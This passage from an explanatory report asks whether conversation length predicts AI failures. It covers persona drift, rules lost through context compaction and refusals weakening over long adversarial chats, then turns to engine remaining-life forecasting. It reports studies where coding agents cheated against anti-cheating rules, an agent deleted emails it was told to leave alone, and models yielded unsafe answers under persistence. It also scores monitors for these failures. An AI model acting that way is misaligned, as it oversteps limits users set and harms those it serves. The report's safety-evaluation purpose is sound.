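| 100 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.72 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
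| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5 had drifted after one message, Haiku 4.5 by the fifth and Sonnet 4.6 by the twenty-fifth. After that, the gaps rose and fell without a clear trend. Most of the estimates for these three models have a margin of error of about 0.4, so small differences in the table mean little. An earlier trial with a fifth as many answers measured Haiku's gap at 0.60 after one message, which would have made its drift seem to start earlier than it did.

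The larger set of sessions shows the same pattern. With Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap in a session ranged from −0.13 to +0.36. Each session's gap had reached its level by the first checkpoints, and it was on average 0.04 smaller in the last third of a session than in the first.

Drift doesn't grow steadily, so an operator can't predict when it will cross a limit by drawing a line through past measurements. For Sonnet 4.6, the gap rose from 0.76 at message 500 to 1.00 at message 1,000. A line through those two points predicts 1.24 at message 1,500, but the measured value was 0.60. An alarm on the gap wouldn't help either, because it would go off within the first 25 messages and stay on for thousands more, whether or not anything went wrong. An operator can still use an early measurement to forecast roughly the level of drift for the rest of the session.

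The method could partly explain the plateau. In most tests, the copy holds only a window of about 30,000 characters from the session, so the model reads no more text at message 9,000 than at message 1,000. When the researchers used the whole history, the gap changed by 0.01 from start to end (95% confidence interval −0.17 to +0.18), which rules out steep growth but not a slow rise.

Dongre and colleagues also saw drift level off, both in simulated customers and in a writing task where they pressed models for eight turns to drop a formal style.

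Session length can be a better predictor of other failures. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tracks two kinds of standing instruction, prohibitions and requirements to include something in every reply. Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but continued to follow the requirements. One likely reason is that each reply with a required phrase gives the model a fresh example to follow, whereas obeying a prohibition adds no visible example to the text.

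### What compaction keeps and loses

Compaction did not reliably remove the drift, even though it removes most of the earlier conversation. The researchers compared the gap before and after five compactions of the long session in four models, and it rose in about as many of the 20 comparisons as it fell. Over all 169 compactions in the larger set, the average change was −0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.074 to +0.019. A full reset would have changed the gap by about −0.17, since the gap in those sessions averaged about 0.17.

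In the long session, however, the "after" measurement came 100 messages after each compaction. Three of the four models had first drifted within 25 messages, so compaction may have reset them briefly and the new messages may have made them drift again before they were measured. Either way, an operator can't rely on compaction to keep a model in character.

Compaction does more damage to instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had coding agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule seldom returns. The number of compactions is therefore a reasonable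 indicator of how many rules have been lost, but the rate of loss differs between models. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. Some of the rise across summaries may reflect a changing mix of models, since some compacted more often than others.

The agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules didn't explain why they cheated. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence that a lost instruction leads to a violation. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a message prompted it to continue but didn't approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had dropped the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions.

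These figures allow us to score a simple monitor that reads each new summary and raises an alarm if the user's instruction is missing:

- It would have caught 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions, or 93%.
- It would also have gone off in 47 of the 70 sessions without deletions, a false-alarm rate of 67%.

As with activation capping, this many false alarms matter little if a program responds to them, because it can restore the instruction with almost no overhead before the agent takes another step. But restoring the instruction doesn't always work. When Wang and colleagues restated it in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

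*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of compaction itself from the effect of losing instructions. Agents worked with the full context, with a summary that kept the limits on what they were allowed to do, or with a summary that left those limits out. No model crossed the limits in the first two conditions, and violations rose sharply in the third. Because the tasks came from areas chosen for having many violations, the experiment is better evidence of what causes violations than of how often they happen.

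Real users probably lose fewer instructions than these experiments suggest. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long, mostly unrelated conversations, and the summaries kept 17% of those instructions on average. Salle and colleagues found that summaries in 44 real coding sessions kept 81% of what users had asked for. But the summaries dropped 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6% of the requirements for what to build. An agent can often recover the build requirements from its files, but instructions about what to leave alone may exist only in the conversation.

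### What a reminder restores

*ContextEcho* also tested whether a reminder of about 80 tokens, inserted just before the question, could reverse drift. The reminder states that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and gives one example of a terse reply to a coding request. With the reminder, nearly all of the 23 models scored close to 3. In Sonnet 4.5, the effect had not faded 20 turns later.

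"Restore" is not quite accurate, because the reminder made Sonnet 4.5 more reserved than it had been without any coding session. The model averaged 3.00 with the reminder and 1.47 after filler. The reminder also gives the model the answer to some of the questions, since it includes a denial of aesthetic preferences shortly before the model is asked what code it finds beautiful.

To test how much of the effect depended on the reminder's content, the researchers inserted short exchanges on other subjects. In ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 with no insertion, 2.00 after an exchange about unit conversions, 2.16 after one about numbered lists and 2.91 after the reminder. The unrelated exchanges thus produced part of the effect, and the reminder's content added the rest. Stating the instruction at the start of the session and again before the question raised the average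 slightly further, to 2.99.

This makes drift easier for an operator to correct than to predict. Reminders take few resources, so an operator can insert them on a schedule without waiting for a warning. The effect of a single reminder may not last, since Dongre and colleagues sometimes saw drift resume in later turns.

### What the gap measures

Drift doesn't seem to depend on the order or content of a session. When ContextEcho shuffled the real session or replaced it with an unrelated one, the gap changed by less than 0.02 in both cases, which is within the margin of error. If drift built up over a session, these changes should have had an effect. The model seems to respond to the kind of text it has just read, whatever happened earlier, which also helps to explain why drift appears so early and then stops growing.

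The measured gap depends on the judge, especially when the gap is small. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored the answers from 19 of the models and gave identical scores 61% of the time. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect, but both found an average gap of 0.32. Judges differed more on the smaller gaps in the 57 sessions. Five judges put the average for Claude Sonnet 5 between −0.12 and +0.17, with a consensus of 0.04, and the study's main judge gave the highest figure. The ranking of models held up across judges, so the large differences between models are more reliable than the claim that Sonnet 5 drifts at all.

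The gap also measures something different from the projection onto the Assistant Axis. When the researchers pushed Qwen 3 32B back toward the Assistant end of the axis, its projection recovered but its answers did not score better. A monitor that tracked only one of these measures could miss a change in the other.

Drift came with both better and worse performance on practical tasks. At 25 points in the long session, the researchers had three models produce the agent's next tool call. The models matched the agent's actual call more closely after reading that session than after reading a GPT session on another task. But they could also learn what the task was from the long session, so the improvement may have nothing to do with drift. The improvement was also a quarter to two thirds smaller when the researchers counted unusable calls as failures.

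Problems appeared when the models had no tools and had to follow a format. When asked for a single command with no introduction, the four Anthropic models complied less often after the session than after filler. At one late point, Sonnet 4.6's replies were almost 14 times as long. Compliance with requests for one word or an exact piece of JSON, a data format that programs read, was unaffected. The overlong replies are a failure for some operators because they could break software that expects a bare command. However, the researchers measured this failure at the same points as the gap and did not test whether the gap rises first.

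None of these tests involved harm. A model that calls Python its favorite language doesn't break a safety rule, and ContextEcho lists ranking one model as "safer" than another among the inappropriate uses of its benchmark.

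## Refusals and safe answers as the context grows

ContextEcho did not test whether long sessions make models less safe. A model that refuses a harmful request at turn 1 might comply with it at turn 50. If context length predicted this change, operators could use it as an early warning, because they can easily count tokens before every reply.

However, other things grow along with the token count. Suppose a customer spends 40 turns pressing the router bot for a refund. The context is then longer than in any of the firm's tests, but it also contains 40 turns of pressure and perhaps a few half-promises from the bot. The length, the pressure and the half-promises could each make a false promise more likely, and the remedy depends on which one does. If the cause is length, the firm can start a fresh session. If it is pressure, the firm needs a monitor that reads the customer's messages, and if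 it is the half-promises, the firm needs to correct what the bot has already written.

### Padding an agent's context

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) varied almost nothing but the number of tokens. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tools and asks them to do both harmless tasks and harmful ones, such as fraud and disinformation. They chose the easiest form of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that difficulty would not hide the effect of length. They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding and measured how much of each task the agent completed and how often it refused.

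The table shows what happened when the padding consisted of random tokens and came after the task description.

| Model | Advertised context limit | Score on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million tokens | Fell to zero, with a steep drop between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens | Fell from about 80% |
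| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 tokens | Fell by 10 points | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tested | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens |

The two models with the largest context limits deteriorated most. Hadeliya and colleagues report that both lost more than 50% of their performance by 100,000 tokens, on harmless and harmful tasks alike, although their detailed results show GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmless tasks halving at 200,000. They also report that Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from 80% as the context grew to 200,000 tokens, but they give the final rate as about 10% in one place and half the original in another, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

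The same padding made one model refuse more and another refuse less, so an operator could not forecast one model's refusals from the other's. The refusal rate is also a poor measure of danger here, because an agent does harm only if it agrees to a harmful task and carries it out. Grok 4 Fast refused less often at 200,000 tokens, but at that length it could not complete even the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than its safety training triggered some of the refusals. Of the four models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 became somewhat more harmful with padding. Its score on harmful tasks rose between 0 and 50,000 tokens, while its refusals dipped.

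Padding also affected the timing of refusals. In some runs, the agent made one or more tool calls before it refused, and with Grok 4 Fast the share of these late refusals grew as the context got longer. Only a small percentage of refusals came late, but an agent that refuses late may already have done some damage. An operator who tracked only the refusal rate would count such a run as safe.

The effect of a given number of tokens depended on their content and position. The decline was slower when padding came before the task, where an agent's past work would normally be, than when it came after. For GPT-4.1-nano, passages of fiction did the least damage, followed by articles related to the task, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks, which did the most. Hadeliya and colleagues acknowledge that code and tool output, which fill most real agents' contexts, might have a different effect.

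Context length mattered less when the harmful request was stated plainly and the model had no task to carry out with tools. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that 15 models responded safely to such requests 100% of the time with no added context, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Gemini-3-flash was an exception, falling to 55%. A token count would have helped predict unsafe responses from that model, but would have been of little use for most of the other models.

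### When the user keeps asking

In a real long conversation, unlike an artificially padded context, the added text usually bears on the request, and some users keep asking after the model has refused. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured what happens to safe answers in this situation. They tested three models with public weights on two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one for dangerous weapons information. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

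For short conversations, they generated two continuations of every message, which gave 2,048 complete paths per starting point, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The number of paths doubles with every message, so for long conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths for each model and request. *Depth* counts the messages from both sides after the opening request, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st.

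| Model | Request | Safe replies at depth 1 | At depth 11 | At depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Averaged over the six rows, the share of safe replies fell by 47 percentage points over the first ten messages (nearly 5 per message) and by another 19 over the next ninety (about 0.2 per message). Depth therefore helps predict safety early in a conversation, but an operator would learn very little from the difference between 40 and 60 messages. The operator would also have hardly any time to act, since safety began to fall around depth 3 or 4, when the model was writing its second reply. The drift in long coding sessions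 also appeared early but then leveled off, while the share of safe replies here kept falling.

Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the simulated user's messages. It generally rated more of these messages safe as conversations went on, and after depth 30 to 40 the share rated safe was near or above half much of the time. Meanwhile, the model's replies kept getting less safe, so a monitor that scored only the latest user message would on average have shown risk falling while it was rising.

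This suggests that the harmfulness of the latest message does not explain the decline, and that earlier requests and partial concessions might. Salmani and Lewis describe the decline as an effect of sustained persistence, but they do not claim to have found the cause and leave open how much of it is due to length. The number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's earlier replies all increased together, and a message that the classifier rates as safe may still serve the harmful goal. Researchers could test the effect of length by running equally long conversations on a harmless subject and making the harmful request only at the end.

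The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because they come from two requests and one automated classifier, and human reviewers might disagree with its labels in a borderline category like medical advice. Each percentage covers all replies at a given depth, including those in conversations that had failed earlier, so it is not the hazard, which has to be calculated from the turn at which each conversation first failed.

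### The model's own earlier replies

Experiments on ordinary tasks have done more to isolate the effect of a model's earlier replies. Many of them build on *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025). Laban and colleagues split complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing a Python function or solving a math problem, into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once.

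The number of tokens did not cause the drop, because every task fit within 20,000 tokens and most within 8,000. Splitting the tasks also did little damage, since the models kept 95% of their original performance when the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. Stronger models did not lose a smaller share of their performance. GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B both lost about 38%.

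Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times to see whether the models had become less able or only less consistent. They measured *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of the ten scores and *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but it had become much harder to predict whether they would do it in a particular conversation.

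Most of this change came when the instruction was split from one message into two. In a test with GPT-4o, unreliability was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. Laban and colleagues chose unusually complex instructions for this test, which may have made the first increase larger.

The timing of the model's first attempt at a full answer could serve as a leading indicator. In the researchers' coding and math tasks, conversations averaged a score of 31% when that attempt came in the first fifth of the turns and 64% when it came in the last fifth. A monitor could detect an early attempt several turns before the end and tell the model to wait for more information. But the simulation may exaggerate the difference, because a correct answer ended the conversation. If the researchers counted only the turns that took place, a first attempt that succeeded would always fall in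 the last fifth.

An early answer could do lasting damage because it stays in the context. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* by replaying finished conversations with the same user messages but with every earlier model reply replaced by "Acknowledged". Over 2,973 conversations, this raised the final score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set, they also repeated the word to match the length of each original reply. The gain was 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with the long one, so it came from removing the content of the earlier replies rather than from shortening them.

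The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the outcome. Some of these conversations would have improved on a second try anyway, because the researchers had picked them for their bad results and tried several replacements in each. They compared edited and unedited replays in one model, Qwen3-14B, and found that the edits improved outcomes more than replaying alone did.

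Other experiments support the finding. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), deleting earlier replies raised accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 points for all six models that answered questions about videos, and wrong earlier replies biased later answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that the same kind of deletion partly restored performance on math problems.

None of these experiments measured refusals, so they don't show whether a model's concessions to a harmful request work in the same way. Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) offer a partial check in *DailySafe*. They wrote 195 everyday conversations of three or four turns in which an ordinary request is risky because of something earlier, such as a user cutting raw chicken on a board and later wanting to prepare tomatoes on it. Merging all the user's messages into one request, which removes the model's earlier replies, made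 seven of the 16 models safer and nine less safe. The changes ranged from −10.8 to +6.5 percentage points. The differences between models were much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol handled the risk in over 92% of conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 55%. However, the conversations were short, and they tested whether models overlook a hazard, which is a different failure from giving in to pressure.

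Multi-turn losses persist in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues, who included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, found that the loss depended on both the model and the task, and that good single-turn results did not predict a small loss. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions and found average losses of up to 30% when the possible answers came one after another.

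Training can remove much of the problem. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to answer math problems split across turns as they would answer complete ones. Before training, the models lost at least 31% of their performance when problems were split. Afterwards, they reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn level. This fits the argument in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that models in these conversations misread what the user wants but can still do the task. A forecast based on the number of turns can therefore become obsolete with the next version of a model.

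### ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI stated that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that the effects of its safety training can weaken as a conversation gets longer. When a user first mentions suicidal intent, for instance, the model may respond properly by suggesting a hotline, yet much later in the same conversation it could give a reply that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or after how many messages, so the statement confirms that the problem occurs in actual use but does not help anyone predict it.

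Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations that it had selected because they were likely to cause failures. In May 2026 it announced a further update in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to take earlier signs of risk into account when it interprets a later request. For risks that span several conversations, a separate model now writes *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time when a serious safety concern arises. OpenAI reports these improvements in safe responses on its internal tests:

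| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI does not give the starting rates for these improvements. If the 50% means that the rate of safe responses rose by half, the earlier rate was at most 67%, since a higher one would now exceed 100%. That test must then have been harder than the one behind the 95% figure, or have measured something different. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for both tests, so the results do not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

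In the update, ChatGPT's answers became safer with safety summaries, which add text to the context. A longer context can therefore improve safety when the extra text helps the model recognize a risk.

Conversation length would also be a bad alarm for this problem because dangerous conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a monitor flagged 90% of these people and only 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 135 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only 12% of its alarms would be right. An alarm based on length would probably do much worse, since many people have long conversations for ordinary reasons.

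Conversation length is, however, a good enough signal for a mild response. ChatGPT suggests taking a break during very long sessions, which barely inconveniences a healthy user. The safety summaries also seem to have little downside, since OpenAI found no meaningful preference between responses with and without them in everyday chats.

### When length is a usable indicator

Token count is most useful when a model's breaking point is known. An operator who had measured Grok 4 Fast's collapse between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens could compact the context or start a new session at 50,000. This would protect the agent's ability to do its work, which declined with length more consistently than refusals did. The breaking point has to be measured on the same model with similar text, because results varied with both the model and the type of padding.

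The number of turns since a user first asked for something harmful probably predicts refusals better than the total length of the context does. The steep decline that Salmani and Lewis measured began with the harmful request, so it is little evidence of how refusals change after 50 turns of chat about router settings. A short context can also be unsafe. Choi and Kwon (2026) found in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* that a single factual update can turn a model's usual safe choice into a harmful one.

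The router firm could run a fairly simple test to find out whether to count turns or demands. It would make the same refund demand after 5, 20 and 45 turns of ordinary setup questions, and after the same numbers of turns of demands for money. If false promises increased in both sets, limiting conversation length would help. If they increased only in the second, the firm should count demands and could let ordinary conversations continue. Either result would let it forecast how the rate of false promises changes with length. To use the count as a warning in individual conversations, the firm would also have to measure how many healthy conversations exceed the limit.

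## How engineers predict the remaining life of an engine

A count of turns or tokens measures how much a model has been used, and mechanics have long serviced machines by a similar count. Taheri, Kolmanovsky and Gusikhin (2019), in *Survey of prognostics methods for condition-based maintenance in engineering systems*, give the example of a car's timing belt, which a garage may replace after five years or 60,000 miles regardless of its condition. This schedule discards belts that are still sound and misses any that wear out early. In *condition-based maintenance*, mechanics instead measure the state of each part and repair it when needed.

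To plan such a repair, engineers estimate the part's remaining useful life, usually in hours, flights or charging cycles. They call this forecasting *prognostics*, while *diagnostics* means finding and identifying a fault that already exists.

### NASA's simulated engines

Prognostic methods need records of machines that ran until they failed, and these are scarce. Ramasso and Saxena explain in *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* (2014) that field data often show a growing fault but seldom continue until the machine fails. NASA therefore simulated the failures with C-MAPSS, a program that models a large turbofan, the type of jet engine that powers most airliners.

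In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (2008), Saxena, Goebel and colleagues used the program to simulate engines wearing out. Each simulated engine starts with a random amount of wear. One or more of its modules then lose airflow and efficiency exponentially, at a rate that varies randomly between engines, until the engine meets a failure criterion.

Researchers have used FD001 more than any of the other resulting datasets. According to *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026), it contains 100 engines that ran to failure and 100 test engines whose records stop before failure. Each record has three operating settings and 21 sensor readings per cycle, which represents one flight. The task is to predict how many cycles each test engine has left. All the engines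 in FD001 have the same fault, a deteriorating high-pressure compressor, and run under the same conditions. The hardest dataset, FD004, has two kinds of fault and six operating conditions.

### From 21 sensors to one health indicator

A *health indicator* is a measured quantity that tracks how far a system has degraded. Engineers can build one from an engine's sensor readings in three steps.

1. They correct for operating conditions. A temperature sensor reads differently at takeoff than at cruising altitude, and the difference can hide the effect of wear. Engineers subtract the sensor's average for the current condition and divide by its standard deviation. The average should come from healthy engines. *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* (2026) points out that an average over whole training records mixes healthy and worn cycles, and uses early-life cycles as a partial remedy.
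2. They select sensors. Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics*, scored the sensors in FD001 on whether they move steadily in one direction, whether they follow a similar course in every engine, and whether they end at similar values when engines fail. Sensor 11 scored 0.81, 0.70 and 0.87. Sensor 14 scored 0.26, 0.01 and 0.31, so it would add little except noise.
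3. They combine the sensors that remain, for example in a weighted sum *h* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ, where the *z*s are the corrected readings. They can fit the weights on past engines so that *h* is close to 1 early in life and close to 0 at failure.

*A Data-Driven Particle Filter Approach for System-Level Prediction of Remaining Useful Life* (Diaz-Gonzalez, Coursey and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scale from 1 to 0 for the performance of simulated drones. It assumes that performance only gets worse unless someone does maintenance, and it treats small recoveries as noise.

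With a physical model of the engine, engineers can give the indicator a physical meaning. *Modeling Propagation of Gas Path Damage* describes a search for the pair of flow and efficiency values that best explains all the sensor readings. Comparing this pair with earlier pairs shows the direction and speed of the damage.

### Setting the failure threshold

Engineers can use the indicator to predict a failure time only if they know the value at which the machine fails. In C-MAPSS, Saxena and colleagues could define that value themselves. Their health index is the smallest of several safety margins, and an engine fails when the index reaches zero. If an engine has 40% of its margin against a compressor stall left but only 15% of its margin against overheating, its health index is 0.15. Averaging the two would give 0.275 and overstate the engine's health, because running out of either margin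 ends its life.

Outside a simulator, the end-of-life threshold is often a convention. Salinas-Camus and colleagues describe a well-known battery dataset in which the experimenters repeatedly charged and discharged batteries until capacity fell to 70% or 80% of its original value. A battery at 79% still works, so its "end of life" depends on how much capacity loss the user can tolerate.

The choice of failure threshold affects the forecast. If an indicator is at 0.5 and falls by 0.01 per cycle, a threshold of 0.1 gives a remaining life of 40 cycles and a threshold of 0.2 gives 30. Better sensors would not settle which threshold is right. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a poorly specified indicator can also bias the estimate, even when the forecasting model is sound.

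### Matching an engine to past failures

With a library of engines that ran to failure, engineers can estimate remaining life by *similarity*. They take the current engine's recent readings, search the library for stretches that look most like them, and note how long each of those engines lasted afterwards. Suppose the three closest matches lasted another 40, 50 and 70 cycles, and engineers weight them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by closeness. The estimate is

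0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 49 cycles.

The spread from 40 to 70 also roughly shows the uncertainty. No one has to specify a threshold, because each old record ends in a failure.

*Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (Dimidov and Frank, 2026) used this method to help general-purpose AI models read engine data. Dimidov and Frank matched the last 30 cycles of each test engine in FD001 to similar stretches of data from past engines, plotted them together and gave the plot to models that accept images. The models made smaller errors when the plot included similar engines than when it included randomly chosen ones.

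### A model of when an indicator crosses its threshold

Engineers can also extrapolate the indicator to the threshold. In the simplest model of this kind, the indicator measures damage, so it starts low and the machine fails when it first reaches a threshold *D*. From its present value *x*, it rises by an average of μ per step, called the *drift*, and also moves up or down at random. After *t* steps its value is

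*X*(*t*) = *x* + μ*t* + σ*B*(*t*),

where *B*(*t*) is a random walk with mean 0 and variance *t*, and σ sets the size of the random movements. Mathematicians call this a Wiener process with drift.

Let *T* be the remaining life, meaning the time at which the indicator first reaches *D*. At that moment,

*D* − *x* = μ*T* + σ*B*(*T*).

The random part averages zero, so the mean remaining life is

mean of *T* = (*D* − *x*)/μ.

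To get the variance, rearrange the equation as σ*B*(*T*) = (*D* − *x*) − μ*T*. The left side has a variance of σ² times the mean of *T*, because the random walk adds σ² per step. The right side has a variance of μ² times the variance of *T*. Setting the two equal gives

variance of *T* = (*D* − *x*)σ²/μ³.

Suppose the threshold is 10, the indicator is at 6 and σ is 1. The table compares a strong trend with one a tenth as strong.

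| Drift μ | Mean remaining life | Standard deviation | Range containing the middle 80% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4/0.5 = 8 steps | √(4/0.125) ≈ 5.7 steps | About 3 to 15 steps |
| 0.05 | 4/0.05 = 80 steps | √(4/0.000125) ≈ 179 steps | About 5 to 190 steps |

The weaker trend makes the mean time to failure ten times longer but its standard deviation about 32 times larger, because the variance is inversely proportional to the cube of the drift. This makes the forecast of 80 steps almost useless. If engineers scheduled the repair for step 40, halfway to the predicted failure, the machine would already have failed in 63% of cases. With the strong trend, a repair at the halfway point would come too late in 23% of cases.

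These figures also depend on engineers knowing the drift exactly. If they estimate it from *n* past steps of the same machine, the standard error is σ/√*n*. For the drift to be at least two standard errors above zero, they need about 16 steps when μ is 0.5 and 1,600 when μ is 0.05. But a machine with the weaker drift takes only 200 steps, on average, to go from 0 to 10. It would usually fail long before engineers could detect a clear trend in its own record, so they would have to estimate the drift from similar machines.

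*Prognostics* (Roemer, Byington and colleagues, 2011) explains that a forecast can be too wide to help an operator. If the range of possible failure times is so wide that the risk of failure today is already unacceptable, the operator has to act immediately.

### Physics, survival and learned models

Physics-based methods calculate the damage itself, such as the growth of a crack under repeated stress. According to Roemer and colleagues, these methods can estimate remaining life before sensors detect any sign of a fault. They require an engineering model of the part and a record of the loads it has carried. Salinas-Camus and colleagues write that the methods work better for single components than for whole systems.

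Survival-based methods, which researchers have also applied to conversations, need only the ages at which past units failed. A common choice is the Weibull distribution, whose hazard at age *t* is

(*k*/λ)(*t*/λ)^(*k*−1),

where λ sets the typical lifetime and *k* determines how the hazard changes. If *k* is greater than 1, the hazard rises with age, as it does for parts that wear out. If *k* equals 1, the hazard is constant, so an old part that still works is no closer to failure than a new one.

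Learned methods train a model, often a neural network, to predict remaining life directly from sensor readings. They need many labeled examples but no health indicator or threshold. Developers often cap the labels. Dimidov and Frank, for example, set every remaining life above 125 cycles to 125. A model trained on these labels can't distinguish an engine with 150 cycles left from one with 250. The cap removes the part of an engine's life when sensor readings are least informative, so errors calculated on capped labels understate how hard it is to forecast far ahead.

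### Scoring forecasts as failure approaches

The usual measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual remaining life. It treats early and late predictions alike, although predicting a failure too late is more dangerous. The 2008 data competition that introduced C-MAPSS therefore used an asymmetric penalty. For an error *d*, the prediction minus the truth, the penalty was

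e^(−*d*/13) − 1 if the prediction was too short, and e^(*d*/10) − 1 if it was too long.

An engine that fails 20 cycles later than predicted adds 3.7 to the score, while one that fails 20 cycles earlier than predicted adds 6.4.

Two other measures show how far ahead a forecast becomes reliable, which the first two do not. The *prognostic horizon* is the time before failure at which predictions come within a fixed distance of the true remaining life and stay there. The *α–λ* test checks whether a prediction made at a chosen point in the machine's life is within a fixed percentage of the true remaining life. With a tolerance of 20%, a prediction must fall between 80 and 120 cycles when 100 remain, and between 8 and 12 when 10 remain. Ramasso and Saxena found that only two of 40 publications on C-MAPSS reported either of these two measures.

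The threshold model shows why the second test is hard to pass. With a drift of 0.5, moving the indicator from 6 to 9 cuts the standard deviation from 5.7 steps to 2.8, but it cuts the mean remaining life from 8 steps to 2. The forecast becomes more precise in steps but less precise as a percentage of the remaining life. Real wear often accelerates, as it does in C-MAPSS, and a stronger drift near the end makes the time of failure easier to predict. Salinas-Camus and colleagues tested three different methods on FD001 and found that all of them did best in an engine's final cycles. They describe this as good for safety but less helpful for planning maintenance.

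A forecast also needs an accurate estimate of its uncertainty. In the same tests, the 95% intervals from one method contained the true remaining life 97% of the time, but they were too wide to support decisions. The other two methods' intervals contained it only 33% and 17% of the time. An operator who trusted those intervals would often face an unexpected failure.

### Current accuracy

*A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (2026) lists published errors of 11 to 16 cycles on FD001. The lowest, 11.12, comes from an elaborate neural network, but a random forest, a much simpler method that averages many decision trees, reached 11.59. Complex networks may gain so little partly because the dataset has few engines. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) calculates that 100 engines are too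 few to guarantee good predictions from any of the deep networks it considers.

These figures probably make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Researchers have tested many models on the same 100 engines, and *Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS* warns that differences between methods' results can come from adapting the methods to those engines. It also states that any claim about safety or maintenance in practice would need evidence collected before engines fail in the field.

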